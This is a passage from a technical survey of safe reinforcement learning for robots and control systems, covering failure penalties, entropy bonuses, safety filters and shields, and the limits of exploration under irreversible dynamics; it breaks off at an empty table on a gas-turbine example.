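5. It updates its value estimates and policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated transitions, giving every violating state a value of −C/(1 − γ).

The simulations are short because prediction errors build up when a network takes its own output as input. Simulation lets the agent experience violations that never happen to the real robot.

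The practical algorithm lacks the theorem's guarantee. It averages over the networks' predictions instead of assuming the worst one, because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. The networks may also all be wrong in the same way, in which case their predictions do not contain the true next state and the model is not calibrated. The value of H is also a guess. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 and kept 10, which worked slightly better. If a robot can delay a fall for more than H steps, the formula may give too small a C.

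They tested SMBPO on the simulated Hopper, half-cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with γ = 0.99 and five random seeds per robot. They compared it with four model-free safe-learning methods, including Recovery RL, and with the algorithm it extends, which is SMBPO with C = 0. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than the model-free methods, with far fewer violations. The version with C = 0 learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed learning.

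The comparison with C = 0 is more informative because it changes only the penalty. The model-free methods were also at a disadvantage because they had no simulated experience to learn from and their safety critics used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which the researchers chose by tuning over 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With a factor of 0.6, a fall ten steps ahead counts for only 0.6% as much as an immediate one. SMBPO still produced violations, as any method that starts with random actions on a robot that can fall is likely to do.

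In later work, the agent still learns about failure inside a model, but the penalty is applied differently. The method of Eisele and colleagues (2026) trains one policy for the task and a separate one for safety, so the penalty no longer has to outweigh the task reward. The safety policy receives a reward of 1 for each simulated step that avoids both violations and regions where the model is uncertain. The first step that fails to avoid either one brings a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) and ends the episode. If this is certain to happen after T rewarded steps, the value is (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ), so the value also indicates how many steps are left. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 corresponds to about 69 steps.

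Treating uncertain regions as failures brings back some of the pessimism that SMBPO dropped. The agent is very restricted at first and gains freedom as new data reduce the model's uncertainty. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walker, Eisele and colleagues report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods, with equal or better task performance. They state that this safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate where its estimated uncertainty is low.

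### What a large penalty does to the task

Massiani and colleagues prove that a large failure penalty does not make a perfectly optimising agent so cautious that it performs its task badly. They use a single penalty p on entering the violation set and assume an upper bound on the time to failure. There is then a finite threshold p\* such that, for every p above it, all optimal policies are safe and earn the highest reward that any safe policy can earn.

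A safe policy never incurs the failure penalty p, so its value does not depend on p. Raising p lowers only the values of policies that end in a violation. Once every such policy is worse than the best safe policy, raising p further does not change the optimal policy or its value inside the safe set.

The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 at the far end and +1 per unit of time while falling, so only the penalty for hitting the ground can make it stay. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time, and the weight of future rewards falls by a factor of e ≈ 2.72 every τ units. With τ = 1, their formula gives:

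| Duration of the fall | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 295 |
| 10 | about 43,900 |

Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a fall of duration 1, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. A more far-sighted robot gives more weight to the impact, but also to the reward it loses by crossing the shelf to safety.

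Applying the penalty earlier also lowers the threshold. If a designer knows of two states on the same path to failure, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earlier one, such as leaving the shelf rather than hitting the ground. This requires knowing at least part of the irrecoverable set. If the designer penalises states from which the agent could recover, the penalty does affect safe policies, and the agent may give up useful behaviour.

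The required penalty also depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a model satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using γ = 0.6:

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | any positive penalty |
| 1 when stationary at the target distance, 0 otherwise | any positive penalty |
| 1 anywhere near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
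| −1 at high speed, with an extra cost for thrust | 136 |

With the third reward, a satellite that is moving too fast to avoid failure can still collect some reward as it passes the target. With the fourth, failure ends the penalties that a safe satellite keeps receiving. Designers often use rewards like these because they guide learning better than a single reward at the goal, but they can also encourage the agent to fail.

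The theorem's result that larger penalties do no harm applies to exact solutions. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. A neural network does not store each state's value separately, so a huge negative value on one side of the boundary can distort the values on the other side. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with such networks, and expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough.

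In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) also found that larger penalties slowed learning, in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5. Their method automatically sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far, and updates it as the agent learns.

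### When failure can be put off indefinitely

Both theorems assume an upper bound on the time to failure, which does not hold for every system. Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x′ = 2x + u, where the agent chooses any u between −1 and 1, and the violation set is all states with |x| > 10. At x = 1, the agent can choose u = −1 and stay there forever. Above 1, even u = −1 doubles the distance from 1 at every step, so the agent will eventually pass 10. The closer to 1 it starts, the longer this can take, without limit.

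The agent can last 14 steps from x = 1.001 and 24 steps from x = 1.000001. Each halving of the distance to the boundary adds about one step, so the number of steps it can last has no upper limit.

No finite penalty is then large enough for every task. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step when x is above 1 and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and C = 10. An agent at x = 1 can step to 1.000001, earn 1 for 24 steps and then incur the penalty forever. Its discounted return is about 1.1, compared with 0 for staying in the safe set. A larger C would make this step worse than staying, but the agent could take a smaller step that delays the penalty further.

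How much this matters depends on how fast the system moves away from the boundary. In standard double precision, the smallest number above 1 is about 1 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. From there the agent lasts only 56 steps, so a C of about 405 is enough for γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1. But if the distance from 1 grew by only 1% per step, the agent could last 916 steps from x = 1.001. That state alone would require a C of about 10,000, even with γ = 0.99.

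Massiani and colleagues argue that real machines do not behave like this. They discuss a standard model of walking in which a robot can take infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall. They cite calculations with this and similar models in which a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps, and say that experience with real robots agrees. They also mention that a honeybee's smooth approach to a surface would in theory take forever, but the bee lands because its legs touch the surface first.

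This is a reasonable defence for walking robots, although the two-step result concerns how quickly a walker can stop, not how long one that is bound to fall can stay upright. The defence is weaker for slow processes, where an operator may be able to delay an inevitable failure for a long time. In those cases, the bound may exist but be too large for a practical penalty.

### When the designer accepts some risk

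The theorems so far apply to agents that can avoid violation with certainty. Designers who use constrained Markov decision processes often allow a small risk of violation instead. Massiani and colleagues show with a two-state example that a penalty may be unable to enforce a limit on that risk.

The agent can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or choose an action that earns 1 but leads to failure and a penalty of p. With γ = 0.1, the reward adds 0.1 to the discounted return and the penalty subtracts 0.01p. The designer lets the agent choose the failing action with a probability of at most 10%. The best policy within this limit chooses it with a probability of exactly 10%.

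No penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. The agent always fails if p is below 10 and never fails if p is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are worth 0, so every probability of failure from 0 to 100% is equally good. (This assumes the agent makes the choice only once.) An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a limit on risk can make randomising necessary. Massiani and colleagues conclude that even the theoretically correct penalty does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will respect the limit.

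Thomas and colleagues sketch their own extension to random outcomes in an appendix. They want the agent to prefer actions with a risk below p to p-irrecoverable ones, whose risk is p or more. They assume that every p-irrecoverable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their argument then needs a C that satisfies

C(qγ^H − p) > r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min.

The paper divides both sides by qγ^H − p to get a minimum value for C. But it also states that q cannot exceed p, which makes qγ^H − p negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. The result is therefore a maximum for C. If r_max is at least 0, this maximum is at most 0, so no penalty meets the condition.

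When p = q = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, each unit added to the penalty C lowers the worst-case value of a safer action by 1, but lowers the best-case value of a riskier one by only 0.9. Raising the penalty therefore shifts this comparison in favor of the riskier action.

A tighter proof would not fully remove the difficulty, because discounting gives less weight to later crashes. Suppose one action has a 0.95% risk of causing a crash at the next step and another has a 1% risk of causing one ten steps later. After discounting, the risks count as 0.94% and 0.90%, so a large enough penalty makes the agent choose the second action, even though it is more dangerous.

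The argument works if there is a clear gap in risk between the two kinds of action. Suppose riskier actions have at least a 1% chance of a violation within ten steps, and safer actions have at most a 0.1% chance. With rewards between 0 and 1, any penalty C above 123 is enough. If the risk of safer actions can reach 0.9%, C must exceed about 22,600, and if that risk can go above about 0.904%, no C satisfies the condition. In the deterministic case with the same γ and H, a C of 0.106 was enough.

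Nangue Tasse and colleagues find a similar dependence for tasks without discounting, in which every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. They prove that an optimal policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending if the penalty exceeds (r_max − r_min)D/K. D is the longest expected duration of an episode under any policy, and r_min and r_max are the ends of a reward range that must include 0. K is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of an unsafe ending, leaving out pairs of equally safe policies, which would usually make K zero. With rewards between −1 and 0 and episodes of up to 100 steps, this threshold is 10,000 if K is 0.01 and 100,000 if K is 0.001.

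Their practical method estimates only the range of values and leaves out K. In random environments, they expect the agent to compensate by raising its penalty each time it accidentally enters an unsafe state, so it learns about the gap in risk through violations.

If some policy carries no risk of failure, the designer can in principle keep raising the penalty. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies constrained reinforcement learning to language models, argues that as the penalty grows without limit, the probability of violation under the optimal policy becomes zero, provided that some policy avoids violation and has a finite return. A drone in gusty wind has no such policy, so as the penalty grows, the expected return of every policy falls without limit and the penalty eventually outweighs the task reward. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm performance when no policy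 is certain to avoid failure, and recommend an explicit limit on risk in such cases.

### Keeping several safe actions available

Even in a deterministic world, the agent may behave randomly by design. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm inside SMBPO, gives the agent a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. The bonus is α times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The entropy is ln n when the policy chooses evenly among n actions. Researchers call α the temperature, and raising it makes the agent behave more randomly. The bonus was originally meant to improve exploration, and *Viability of Future Actions*, from 2025, examines how it affects safety.

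An entropy bonus weakens the penalty theorem. With the bonus, the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value and α is the bonus's weight, so every action has a nonzero probability. Suppose there is one safe and one unsafe action, and the unsafe one is worth 10 less. With α = 1, the agent chooses the unsafe action about 0.005% of the time, which gives a 4% chance of choosing it at least once in 1,000 such choices. With α = 2, the probability per choice rises to 0.7%.

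*Viability of Future Actions* proves that a large enough penalty can make the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes, but no finite penalty makes it zero. However, a large enough finite penalty does make the most likely action in every safe state safe. A designer can therefore train the stochastic policy and then deploy an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action, although this doesn't protect the agent during training.

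The bonus also has the benefit of encouraging the agent to stay away from the boundary of the safe set. Fewer actions are safe near the boundary, so a policy that avoids the unsafe ones earns a smaller bonus. As the toy car's gap shrinks at speed 5, its safe actions fall from three to two and then to one, and the largest bonus a safe policy can earn falls from 1.10α to 0.69α and then to 0. The bonus therefore rewards the car for slowing down before braking becomes its only safe action, which makes it less likely to crash if something disturbs its actions.

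The agent also has to take later states into account, because a state might have many safe actions, most of which lead to states with only one safe action. *Viability of Future Actions* therefore measures robustness by a policy's total discounted entropy over time, and proves that this total never falls as the temperature rises, as long as the agent is restricted to safe policies. The link between this total and actual resistance to disturbances has so far been shown empirically but not proved.

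In a grid world with a cliff between the start and the goal, the agent walked along the edge at low temperatures and took a longer path further away at higher ones. When a penalty for falling replaced the fence along the cliff, any fixed penalty became too small once the temperature rose high enough, partly because the agent kept earning the entropy bonus after it fell. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature.

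The researchers then trained policies for a pendulum and the Hopper robot without disturbances, using 25 random seeds for each temperature. They tested each policy over 100 episodes, taking its most likely action at each step and adding random noise. The reward encouraged the pendulum to move towards an angle of 40°, where its motor was too weak to hold it up. The table shows the average share of episodes without a violation.

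| Temperature α | Pendulum, noise up to 50% of maximum action | Pendulum, noise up to 80% | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

For the pendulum, the benefit is large and consistent up to a temperature of 0.9. It comes from leaning less far towards the target, which lowers the task reward. The Hopper results vary much more between training runs, and the success rate does not rise steadily with temperature. Even without noise, the Hopper sometimes fell at most temperatures, despite a penalty that the paper gives as 500 in one place and 300 in another. The guarantee may not hold for a learned policy because the penalty is below the unknown threshold or because the policy's value estimates are wrong, and we can't tell which from the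 falls alone.

At high temperatures, some of the Hopper agents learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. This is probably the most robust behaviour available to them, but it fails the task of hopping forward.

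## Blocking or replacing actions while the agent runs

A failure penalty changes what an agent learns to prefer, but it can't stop a half-trained agent from choosing a disastrous action. A safety filter, which some researchers call a shield, can. It goes through the same loop at every step:

1. The task policy, which pursues the task reward, proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state and checks whether the system could still avoid violation from there.
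3. If so, the system executes the proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes another one.

The filter has to check the next state because checking only the current one can be too late. Suppose the toy car is at d = 16, v = 5 and the task policy proposes to accelerate. The current state is in the safe set, so a filter that checked only that state would let the car accelerate to d = 10, v = 6. A car at speed 6 needs a gap of 16, so no later intervention could save it. If a replacement action takes effect one step after the check, the filter has to check two steps ahead.

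### Choosing the replacement

At d = 16, v = 5, holding speed and braking are both safe, so the filter has to choose between them. It can choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, which here is holding speed. This interferes least with the task, but it brings the car to d = 11, v = 5, where only full braking avoids a crash. The filter can instead use a backup policy that brakes. This slows progress more, but it brings the car to d = 12, v = 4, where it can still safely hold its speed.

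A filter that picks the nearest safe action requires a way to identify the safe actions, whereas a filter with a backup policy only requires a check that the policy still works. A third option is a recovery policy trained to reduce the estimated risk. It requires no hand-designed controller, but it can be wrong in the same states as the risk estimate.

The Dyna-style filter of Eisele and colleagues replaces each unsafe action the agent proposes with the nearest safe one. In each state, a neural network separates safe from unsafe actions with a straight boundary, and the filter moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest point on that boundary. If the action is a single number a between −1 and 1, the network outputs a number u, also between −1 and 1 but not 0. The sign of u determines which side of the boundary is safe, and its size determines how much of the range is forbidden. For u = 0.75,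 the rule is a ≥ 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter changes a proposal of −0.2 to 0.5. Training penalises large values of u, which keeps the filter from forbidding more than it needs to.

A single straight boundary between safe and unsafe actions suits systems in which the action affects the motion linearly, but it can't describe every case. For example, if a car can avoid an obstacle by steering hard left or hard right but not by going straight, the safe actions form two separate groups, and one boundary can keep only one of them.

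### Recovery RL

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) is an early filter in which the agent learns both a safety critic, which estimates discounted risk, and a recovery policy. The recovery policy takes over from the task policy when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε.

Discounting means the threshold also limits how far ahead the filter can detect violations. With a discount factor of 0.8, a violation that is certain to occur in five steps has a risk of 0.33, and one that is certain to occur in six has a risk of 0.26. A filter with ε = 0.3 would therefore accept an action that makes a crash certain in six steps, even if its critic were exact. For the toy car, it would accept braking at d = 21, v = 7, which is already an irrecoverable state.

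The agent starts with recorded examples of violations so that it doesn't have to discover them all. For the navigation tasks, the researchers started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. They supplied 20,000 recorded transitions for a task in which a simulated robot arm pulls one block out of a group without toppling any, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Performance was much worse without training on these examples first, and it dropped far less when the critic and recovery policy were frozen after that training.

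Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, against five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. Four of the five used a safety critic with the same early training, so the comparison is mostly between ways of using a critic. They scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method.

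They also tested it on a surgical research robot that had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Over three runs, its ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. This shows that a learned filter can work from images, but the ratio is a poor measure of absolute safety, because a score of about 10 could mean nine successes and no violations, or 1,000 successes and 100 violations.

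In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either recovery was impossible by then or the recovery policy failed to achieve it. On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than one that relied on the critic alone, so at least some of the failures there were probably avoidable.

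Recovery RL has no formal safety guarantee. Later filters also separate pursuing the task from avoiding violations, but use different methods to determine when to intervene.

### A shield with a backup policy and a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli replace the safety critic with an explicit prediction. Their shield learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. This uncertainty is higher in regions with little data. As in other backup methods, the designer supplies a backup controller, here a linear one, and an invariant region that the system never leaves while that controller is running.

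To check an action, the shield predicts what happens if the agent takes it and then follows the backup controller for N steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid avoids the violation set and the last one lies entirely inside the invariant region. Otherwise the backup controller acts, since the check at the previous step already established that it works from the current state.

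The theorem limits the total risk over a run by adding up a small tolerance for each step. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the bound is 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system starts inside the invariant region, and the backup controller keeps it there under every allowed disturbance and measurement error.
- The dynamics have no jumps, and a small change in state or action has a limited effect.
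- The Gaussian processes are calibrated, so their errors stay within the stated uncertainty. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The predicted states are close enough to a normal distribution that the method can ignore any skew.

The first assumption requires considerable knowledge of a system whose dynamics are supposed to be unknown. For the Hopper robot, the researchers designed the backup controller with a linear model extracted from the simulator.

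The paper's method also has a gap, because it sizes the ellipsoids with the formula for a single normally distributed variable. At a tolerance of 0.0001, an ellipsoid of that size contains a four-variable state, such as that of a cart and pole, only about 99.2% of the time. The state must also stay within the limits at all N steps. A state can leave the ellipsoid without violating the limits, so the real risk may be much lower, but the stated bound does not follow from the method as written.

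An advantage of this calculation is that stricter tolerances cost nothing extra. A shield that instead simulated random outcomes would need about 46,000 runs per check at a tolerance of 0.0001. (The paper gives its usual tolerance as 0.00001, but this number and its listed safety bounds both match 0.0001.)

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks, with five runs per task. The table shows the average return on five of the tasks and, in brackets, the share of episodes without a violation. DMPS is an earlier shield that needs the exact dynamics, and Goodall and Belardinelli removed noise and disturbances from the tasks they ran it on. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit only the expected cost.

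| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Balance it at a target speed | 31 (100%) | 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 91 (100%) | 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Steer round a badly placed obstacle | 23 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
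| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield had no violations on any of the ten tasks at the end of training. It had some earlier, while the Gaussian processes were still badly calibrated, so the theorem's third assumption matters in practice. The second row shows that the shield can greatly reduce reward.

The Hopper result is less impressive than it looks because the shield intervened at every step, and the return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The test in effect measured how well the backup controller can keep the robot standing still. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the invariant region, and that finding a large enough region for such robots remains an open problem.

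### Filters learned without a backup controller

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, need neither a model nor a backup controller. They train a second agent purely for safety with ordinary Q-learning. At each step without a violation, the safety agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 that grows with its distance from the violation set. On entering that set at time t, it receives a penalty of

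1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)).

The penalty grows with time to cancel out discounting. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 at the start of an episode, 273 at step 100 and about 15,200 at step 500. With this penalty and an exact value function, every safe state has a positive value, and every state from which a violation within the episode is unavoidable has a negative value. The filter accepts a proposed action if its value is above a threshold (0 in theory) and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

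This removes the need to assume a bound on the time to failure, but it only counts failures that happen before the episode ends. An irrecoverable state near the end of an episode can therefore have a positive value if the crash would come after the last step.

The guarantee also requires an exact value function, so in practice Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough. In their main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle that blocks the shortest path to its goal. They chose a threshold of 67.38 by trying different values. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

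| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Task policy with the filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 2.8 | 100% |
| Fixed failure penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

The filtered policy has the highest return of the three methods that had no violations, but the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The same filter also kept a random policy and two of three separately trained policies free of violations. The third trained policy avoided violations in 98.8% of episodes.

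The researchers then tried the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb had to stay within 30° of vertical while a fixed sequence of commands pushed it further. They trained the filter in a simulator fitted to data from the limb, but the simulator was typically off by about 15°, half the permitted angle. The filter kept the limb within the limit only with the threshold at 90, which made it very conservative. This is encouraging evidence that caution can make up for a bad simulator, but a test with one sequence of commands can't show how often this would work.

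Eisele and colleagues also use no backup controller, but their filter has to work during training. On the cart-pole task, where the cart had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range, the agent failed at most once in each of ten training runs. The reported hundredfold drop in failures also holds against a similar model-based method without a filter, although that method earned more reward on both cart-pole and the simulated walker. For every method, the counts exclude failures while collecting the initial data, so they don't measure how many failures occur when learning from scratch.

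How the filter described safe actions strongly affected its reliability. When the network had to learn the boundary's direction and position as unrestricted numbers, it produced no reliable filter on the cart-pole task. Violations also increased when training didn't return to situations where the filter had failed.

### Two controllers acting at once

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) uses a regular controller and an emergency controller that both act at every step, whereas a filter normally intervenes only when the agent proposes a dangerous action. The next state depends on both controllers' actions, as if one controlled a car's throttle and the other its brakes. The emergency controller chooses the action that works best against the worst possible regular action, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular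 controller choosing sensible actions.

The emergency controller maximises

λ = lim (1/n) log P(no violation in the first n steps), as n grows.

For the drone with a 0.001 chance of crashing at each step, λ is about −0.001. Halving that risk raises λ to about −0.0005, so λ can rank policies even when every policy eventually fails and the safe set is empty. The regular controller minimises its average cost given that the system never enters the violation set. If some risk is unavoidable, this average covers only the runs that survive.

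Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's learned values converge to the correct ones. They also prove that the final policy never causes a violation, under the further assumption that some emergency policy can keep the system out of the violation set at the next step from every non-violating state, whatever the regular controller does. Such an emergency policy could avoid violations forever by doing this at every step, so the assumption implies that the system has no irrecoverable states.

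The toy car doesn't meet the condition, because every action from d = 2, v = 4 crashes it. A designer could first add all the irrecoverable states to the violation set, but would need to know the boundary in advance. The guarantee also doesn't cover training or any policy produced by a finite amount of training. Lin and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid world and a simulated driving task, and present the results as evidence that it is safe and effective.

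### What filtering does to learning

When a filter replaces an action, the agent can record either the proposed action or the replacement. Suppose the toy car's policy proposes accelerating at d = 16, v = 5, but the filter brakes instead, and the car moves to d = 12, v = 4. If the agent records accelerating as the action, a dynamics model trained on the record will learn that accelerating slows the car down. If the agent records only braking, the task policy gets no information about what happens when it proposes accelerating, and may keep proposing it.

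Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, and the Dyna-style method of Eisele and colleagues both record the action the task policy proposes and the action the agent executes. The task policy learns from the proposed action, as if the filter were part of the environment. The safety critic in Recovery RL and the dynamics model in the Dyna-style method learn from the executed action. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed the block task.

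Recording proposals can make a policy dependent on the filter. At d = 11, v = 5, the filter makes the car brake whatever the policy proposes, so all three proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward. These rewards don't teach the policy to brake, and the car may crash if someone switches the filter off. To counter this, Eisele and colleagues subtract the distance between the proposed and executed actions from the reward. In the toy car, this would reduce the reward by 2 at this point if the policy proposed accelerating, and leave it unchanged if the policy proposed braking.

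A policy can also remain unsafe when it trains without the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli trained their policy in unshielded simulations that ended at the first violation, with no further reward. After training, the policy was still unsafe without the shield. Losing future reward is a weak deterrent if the behaviour that leads to a violation earns enough reward first.

Sue and colleagues switch on the filter only after training, so the agent still commits violations while it learns, and the task policy never learns to work around the filter. They warn that this can cause a deadlock when the task and safety conflict. For example, a policy that has learned only the direct route to a goal may keep trying to drive through an obstacle while the filter keeps steering it away.

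Errors in the filter also affect what the agent can learn. If the filter accepts a doomed state, the resulting violation is evidence of the mistake, but if it rejects a recoverable state, the agent never goes there and gets no such evidence. For example, a filter that wrongly requires a gap of 20 at speed 5 keeps the toy car out of every state with that speed and a gap between 11 and 19, so the agent never observes that the car could have stopped.

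The Dyna-style method partly avoids this trap, because its filter loosens as new data reduce the model's uncertainty. On the cart-pole task, the initial data lay far from the goal, and the permitted region grew until the agent could reach it. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the region also grew, but performance stagnated, and Eisele and colleagues name efficient expansion in such systems as a limitation. Nor does the method help much if the model is confidently wrong about a failure, because the filter then keeps the agent away from the evidence. (Asking a person for help is another way to get that evidence.)

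### When no safe action is left

In an irrecoverable state, a filter has no safe replacement action, but it still has to output something. The shield of Goodall and Belardinelli runs its backup controller even if that controller can't succeed. The boundary in Eisele and colleagues' filter always leaves some actions on the permitted side, so the filter labels some actions viable even when none is. Recovery RL and the Q-learning filter choose the action with the best safety score, which in an irrecoverable state is usually the one that delays the violation longest.

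Delaying a failure often reduces its harm, but not always. At d = 10, v = 5, braking fully instead of holding speed delays the toy car's crash and reduces the speed at impact from 5 to 1. But suppose a drone is losing power over a crowded street and has an empty roof below it. Flying on would delay the crash but endanger people in the street, whereas a hard landing on the roof would hurt nobody. If the violation set contains both crashes, a filter that only measures time to failure will keep the drone flying.

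Reducing harm therefore requires a measure of how bad each violation is, such as impact speed. Li and colleagues partly do this by minimising the worst future violation from states outside the safe set, and FISOR also keeps violations small there. Both methods take their measure of severity from the constraint, so a designer who cares about injuries has to include injuries in the constraint.

Alerting a person is useful only if the person has enough time to respond and can do something the agent can't. A state is irrecoverable relative to the agent's own actions, so someone who can move the obstacle or catch the falling robot may still prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the activation of the recovery policy as a signal to ask for human intervention. At ten decisions per second, however, the four steps before the toy car's crash last 0.4 seconds, which is too short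 for most people to respond, so the alarm has to sound while the car is still in a recoverable state. Delaying the failure can also help by giving the person more time.

The right choice also depends on how reliable the filter's judgement is, since it may have rejected a state from which the agent could recover. Suppose that driving into a ditch causes damage of 10, while braking avoids all damage with probability p and otherwise ends in a full crash, which causes damage of 100. Braking has an expected damage of 100(1 − p), so it is better only if p is above 90%. If p is known to be 0, the ditch is clearly better, but a filter that often rejects recoverable states would often put the car in the ditch unnecessarily. A threshold suitable for replacing an action may therefore be much too low for giving up on recovery.

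## Exploring before the boundary is known

A filter can block a dangerous action only if it can predict where the action leads. In an unfamiliar system the agent often can't predict this, and the only direct test of an untried action is to take it. If the action leads to an irrecoverable state, the agent finds out too late.

### Why trial and error can't settle it

Suppose an agent can either wait, which it knows to be harmless and which earns 0.5 per step, or press an unmarked button. In one possible world the button earns 1 per step forever, and in another it makes a violation certain. As long as the agent waits, it sees the same things in both worlds, so its probability q of ever pressing the button is the same in both. In the bad world it causes a violation with probability q, and in the good world it misses the better action with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so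 no learning algorithm can be certain both to stay safe and to find the better action.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a harsher version called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no harmless option. For any rule the agent follows, the outcomes can be assigned to the two actions so that it picks the bad one with probability at least one half.

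Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can make up for any error. For example, it may assume that the agent is reset after each episode, or that every state is reachable from every other. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious version of this assumption in some definitions of regret. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with some reference policy, and these definitions make the comparison only in the states that the learner reaches. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

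*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a more general negative result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance eventually matches the best possible. Roughly, in an environment with repeated chances of destruction, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The result is not limited to finite-state environments, so the paper argues that the problem will not go away as AI advances.

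To do better, the agent needs information about untried actions that doesn't come from trying them. Researchers supply it in several ways, usually in combination:

- **A known safe start** gives the agent somewhere to collect its first data. It isn't enough by itself, as the unmarked button shows.
- **A backup policy** lets the agent try an action and then retreat, provided that the action doesn't take it beyond the backup policy's reach.
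- **Smoothness** means that similar states are about equally dangerous, so a measurement in one state also says something about its neighbours.
- **A calibrated model** lets the agent rule out some dangers without meeting them.
- **A helper** already knows which actions are dangerous, or can repair the damage.

### Exploring a gas turbine level by level

An early method combined a safe start, a backup policy and a form of smoothness. Hans and colleagues tested it on a simulated gas turbine whose state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the amount of humming h in the combustion chamber. Strong humming can damage the turbine. At each step, the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. The new humming and the reward are then

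h′ = max{ 2f′h, f′/5 } and r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)².

A transition is fatal if its reward is below −1. More fuel earns more reward, but humming grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5.

At a fuel level of 0.9, humming is immediately fatal only above about 10.5. But the agent needs eight steps to cut the fuel to 0.5, and humming grows during the first seven. Even with the fastest possible cut, humming is multiplied by 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 9.8. The fatal level also falls with the fuel, to about 7.17 at 0.5. Since 7.17 / 9.8 ≈ 0.73, an agent at a fuel level of 0.9 cannot recover if humming is above about 0.73. The table shows the fastest possible cut from two starting points, one on each side of this limit.

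| Step | Fuel | Humming, starting at 0.70 | Humming, starting at 0.80 | Fatal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
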